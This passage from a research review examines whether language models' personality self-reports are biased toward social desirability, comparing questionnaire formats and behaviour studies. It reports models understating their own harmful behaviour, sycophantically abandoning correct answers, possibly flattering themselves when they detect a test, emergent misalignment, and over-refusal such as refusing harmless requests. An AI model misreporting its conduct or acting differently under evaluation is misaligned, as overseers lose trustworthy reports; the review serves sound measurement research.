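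A comparison of different questionnaires can mislead if the forced-choice ones contain better statements. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) addressed this in a further set of meta-analyses by using only studies in which the two formats had matched content, as Stehlík (2024) explains in *Fighting with faking in personality assessments*. Later researchers cite both meta-analyses as evidence that well-matched forced-choice measures resist faking better than ratings do. Okada and colleagues use Speer and colleagues' figures as a human benchmark, and consider the models' shifts on ratings similar in size to those of people told to fake. They warn that the human figures mix many questionnaires and scoring methods, and that nobody has yet given their matched pairs to people.

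Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, tested the conflict between matching and keying directly. They arranged the same 60 statements into four forced-choice versions, each with 20 blocks of three. More than 2,000 people answered one of these versions and an ordinary rating version honestly. Three months later, 1,177 people answered again while imagining that they were applying for their dream job. The figures are averages over six traits, corrected for unreliability, and the desirability gaps are on a 5-point scale:

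| Version | Average desirability gap within a block | Blocks with mixed keying | Shift when faking | Correlation with honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.37 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0.86 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | – |

The fourth version was easier to fake than the ratings, probably because putting an attractive statement next to an unattractive one makes the right answer more obvious. The first version was the hardest to fake, but it agreed least with the ratings and produced rather different correlations between the traits. The middle versions did reasonably well at both resisting faking and agreeing with the ratings. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing the keying in no more than about 30% of blocks.

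Agreement with ratings is an imperfect standard, since ratings are also biased. Ratings explained an average of 24% of the variance in other self-rated outcomes, compared with 14–21% for the forced-choice versions. For more objective outcomes such as education and wages, ratings explained 8.5% and the forced-choice versions 7–10%. Some of the ratings' apparent advantage may therefore come from people using rating scales the same way on both questionnaires.

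By this standard, Okada and colleagues tested language models with an extreme design, in which the pairs were very tightly matched and none had mixed keying once neuroticism is renamed. A natural next step would be to include a few truly mixed pairs, which would probably allow somewhat more faking but give more information about trait levels.

### Forced choice without a faking test

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared forced choice with rating scales in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They grouped 120 Big Five items into blocks of three statements whose desirability ratings differed by no more than two points on a 10-point scale, and asked the models to rank the statements in each block by how well they described them. The models answered as AI systems, not as personas. They scored high on conscientiousness and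 agreeableness and low on neuroticism in both formats.

Extraversion scores were low to moderate with ratings and much lower with forced choice. Li, Shi and colleagues think the lower score is closer to what the models are really like, since a language model has no need for parties or friends. A simpler explanation is the scoring. The statement ranked first earned 1 point, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs flipped for reverse-keyed statements. When the statements in a block are all desirable or all undesirable, the points add up to zero once neuroticism is counted as emotional stability. A model that scores high on three traits must then score low on the others, even if it is quite sociable. This constant sum would also help explain why forced choice separated the five traits more clearly than ratings did.

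The study also reports higher consistency for forced choice (0.78 to 0.93) than for ratings (0.33 to 0.85), but the two indices measure different things. The forced-choice index is the share of presentations in which a model gave its more common ranking of two statements as their order changed. It therefore can't fall below 0.50, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The rating index compares forward-keyed items with reverse-keyed items whose scores have been flipped. A model that answered 4 to everything on the 7-point scale would get a perfect 1, while Llama 3.1 8B's 0.33 corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points between the two kinds of item. Forced choice has the advantage of removing that sort of directional bias, but the study did not ask any model to fake its answers, so it has no direct evidence on social desirability.

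Comparisons also introduce position bias, because a model with no clear preference may pick a statement for its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers looked increasingly random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Well-matched statements could make position bias worse by giving the model less reason to prefer either. Okada and colleagues placed the statements on the left or right at random, and Li, Shi and colleagues presented each block in all six orders. Both methods keep position bias from favouring a particular trait, though random placement still leaves some noise in the scores.

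Researchers can check whether the forced-choice format produced a result by repeating the measurement with ratings. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 playing 50 characters in 500 scenarios. Conscientious characters were less likely to choose to express their feelings genuinely, which could have resulted from having to pick one of three strategies. When the model rated each strategy separately, the correlation was still negative, at −0.52.

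## Whether desirable answers match behaviour

A model that describes itself as patient and kind may be right, so researchers can't establish social desirability bias from its answers alone. They also have to look at how the model behaves.

A desirable score has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | If the signs of a test disappear | Link with behaviour | If training changes the behaviour |
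|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description: the model is patient and reports it correctly | Score stays the same | Models with higher scores behave more patiently | Score changes too |
| Learned self-description: training taught the model to call itself patient, whatever it does | Score stays the same | Weak or absent | Score may not change |
| Adjustment to the test: the model flatters itself because it detects an assessment | Score becomes less flattering | Weak in ordinary use, but possibly strong in tasks that also look like tests | Depends on what the assessor seems to want |

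A model can fit all three if it is fairly patient, describes itself as more patient than it is, and exaggerates a little further when it detects a test. The last column reflects a demanding standard from measurement theory, which Lin (2027) adopts in *From Prompts to Constructs*. Under this standard, a score is valid only if the respondent has the attribute being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

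Most studies correlate self-reports with behaviour, which tests whether models that rate themselves as kinder also behave more kindly. A correlation can't detect an exaggeration that every model shares, because adding one point to every self-rating leaves it unchanged. It can also miss accurate self-reports, because if all the models are equally kind and rate themselves accurately, there is no variation to correlate.

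### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion*, the 2025 study that compared base models with their tuned versions, also tested whether trait scores predict behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text versions of four psychological tasks:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards win points and others lose them.
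- Stereotyping: the model matches words for two social groups, such as typical names, with good or bad attributes.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states it again on review. One measure compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two statements of confidence.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion.

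Research on people suggests which direction each link between a trait and a task should run. For example, higher extraversion should go with more risk-taking. In language models, only about 24% of these links were significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance.

The largest Qwen model, Qwen3 235B, did better, with links in the expected direction 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was the only one of the 12 models whose confidence interval lay above 50%. That is not very surprising, because if every model were at chance and the intervals were independent, at least one would lie above 50% about 26% of the time (1 − 0.975¹²).

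These results are weaker evidence against accurate self-description than they look. The analysis related scores to behaviour across runs of the same model, which differed only in a generic system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. Such runs probably differ little, and mostly through noise, so we would expect weak correlations with behaviour even if the self-reports were accurate. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20.

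The tasks also rely on assumptions from human research. Agreeable people tend to conform, but a developer may train a chatbot to be kind without giving in. A model that politely keeps to its moral judgment would be correct to describe itself as agreeable, yet its behaviour would be scored as not matching that description.

A second experiment avoids the problem of small differences because it used prompts to change the self-reports a lot. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested how well the trait scores predicted whether the persona was present. Each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while a standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). Across three ways of writing the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy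 never exceeded 0.32. A persona of strong self-control raised self-reported self-regulation without a significant effect on risk-taking. This is better evidence for learned self-description, since the instructions changed what the models wrote about themselves but had little effect on what they did.

### A questionnaire written for models

Human traits may simply be the wrong categories for describing chatbots. To test this, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, he reports that the answers of 25 models from 17 developers yielded five factors:

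- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request;
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgment;
- guardedness, or caution and refusal of ambiguous requests;
- boldness, or original and opinionated answers;
- verbosity, or disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Every factor had an alpha of at least 0.93 and reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras split the data in half.

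He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests, five per request from each model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five qualities, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. The correlations below are across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Highest observable value | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
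|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

The third column is a reliability ceiling. Ratings contain noise, and nothing can correlate perfectly with a noisy measure. The highest correlation we can expect to observe is

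r_max = √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of ratings)

The self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, so their highest possible correlation with people's ratings is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For verbosity, that reliability was 0.31, which gives a maximum of 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. For guardedness, the maximum is 0.79 and the observed correlation is slightly negative, so noisy ratings can't explain the lack of a positive correlation. People could see stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the self-reports did not reflect them. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

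Even the result for verbosity is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

The ceiling also accounts for random noise but not for directional response bias. Contreras found small gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but the final boldness and verbosity scales contain few reverse-keyed items, so this comparison is a weak check for both.

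The response format may matter as much as the subject. Contreras measured the same tendencies with ordinary items and with items that offered a choice of actions in a short scenario. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that, across 24 models, stated preferences matched choices much better when the models could answer neutrally or abstain while stating their preferences. When the models could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

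### Why agreement with judge models is weak support

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher using only judge models would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Judge models and the models they rate have had similar training, so they may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. A model that describes itself as that kind of assistant may also write replies that a judge sees as fitting the description, even if people notice no difference. Using several judges doesn't solve this, because judges that agree can share the same bias. Judges can also rely too heavily on one feature. For example, their ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

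The evidence for a special link between self-reports and judges is modest. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.042), with no correction for testing several factors. Contreras also could not rule out that self-reports, judges and people all measured the same quality with different amounts of noise. Human ratings are still the better standard for how a chatbot comes across to its users.

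### Whether models understate their faults

Some studies compare the level of a self-report with the level of the behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour only in scenarios on which people disagreed, because a sensible model should override its general tendencies when one answer is clearly right.

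All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. This looks like flattering self-description, though the two scales are not directly comparable, because the share of impulsive recommendations depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive option. The finding that self-reports often failed to rank the models correctly does not require the scales to be comparable.

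*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models' questionnaire scores differed from their behaviour in scenarios by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for rash behaviour under strong emotion. Models often reported more impulsivity than they showed there, so inaccurate self-reports are not always flattering. Behaviour also varied considerably depending on whether a model was making its own decisions, giving advice or carrying out a task, so a self-report could match a model's behaviour in one of these roles but not in another.

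In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide the most direct test by asking models to predict how often they would behave in particular ways. They used nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the sycophancy evaluation, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer after a user objected, separately for each exam subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted 0% for every subject.

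Blandfort and Pawar compared such answers with predictions that involved no self-knowledge:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
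| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves was no more informative than asking them about AI in general. When models saw the exact items, their answers matched their own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). This supports the explanation that models describe themselves using a learned, general idea of how AI assistants behave.

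On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also underestimated their own rates, by 42 points on a test of misuse under pressure. This is a measured error in the socially desirable direction, whereas a high agreeableness score does not by itself show that a model's answers are wrong. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behaviour, but they added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so that comparison needs repeating.

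The understatement could be a learned habit or an adjustment to the test. One of the researchers' checks was a list experiment, in which a respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, so nobody can tell which ones it admitted to. This revealed no knowledge that direct questions had missed, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment. But the researchers did not measure test awareness. If a model recognised the evaluations, it may have behaved differently than it would in ordinary use, and the true size of the error would then differ from the measured size.

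### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The strongest evidence that questionnaire answers match behaviour comes from models playing personas. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which later appeared in a peer-reviewed version, used 2,250 prompts that each set one Big Five trait to one of nine levels. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered a questionnaire and wrote social media posts under each prompt, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores and the estimates from posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people.

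The prompt can explain this correlation without any self-knowledge. If a prompt influences both the questionnaire score and the posts, and nothing else connects them, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with the prompt. The prompted trait level typically correlated at 0.80 or more with questionnaire scores and at 0.68 to 0.82 with the posts. Values of 0.90 and 0.75, for example, would produce a correlation of about 0.68 between scores and posts. The prompts also covered the whole range of each trait, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. The study therefore shows that these models can play a character consistently in two formats, but not that an assistant without a persona describes itself accurately.

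Personas can affect a model's test scores as well as its writing style. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that personas with very low conscientiousness lowered scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. Those prompts called the model "extremely careless" and "extremely lazy", so it may have given some of the wrong answers because it was playing the role.

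*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a link between agreeableness and sycophancy that *The Personality Illusion* did not find. In nine of 13 fairly small open models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. One of the exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B, was sycophantic every time, so its sycophancy could not vary with agreeableness. The two studies used different models, personas and measures of sycophancy, and it is unclear which difference contributes most to their conflicting results.

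More specific questions also predict behaviour better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by the same team, replaced broad traits with intentions and attitudes about the task itself, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When 11 models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. Big Five scores still barely predicted behaviour.

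Much of that success depended on the models seeing their own answers:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the self-reports stayed fairly stable between conversations but the behaviour did not. The model's earlier answers apparently influenced its later behaviour, and so partly produced the match between the two. For honesty, the link between self-reports and behaviour mostly held, which is better evidence of accurate self-description. For stereotyping, the link was reversed, and stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses.

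Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link overall between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The earlier result may have been due to chance, or specific to the questions used.

Retraining models provides evidence on Lin's standard that a change in the attribute should change the score. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general (emergent misalignment). *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including original versions, harmful versions and versions realigned by further training. Harmful intentions correlated at 0.90 with actual harmfulness and at 0.89 with the models' assessments of themselves. These models reported undesirable qualities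 when they had them, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of describing themselves favourably.

The result does not hold for every kind of retraining. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models retrained on six different sets of examples and found that self-description matched conduct in some models but not in others. Two ordinary assistants also probably differ much less from each other than a deliberately corrupted model does from its original, so self-reports that can identify the corrupted model may still not show which assistant is kinder.
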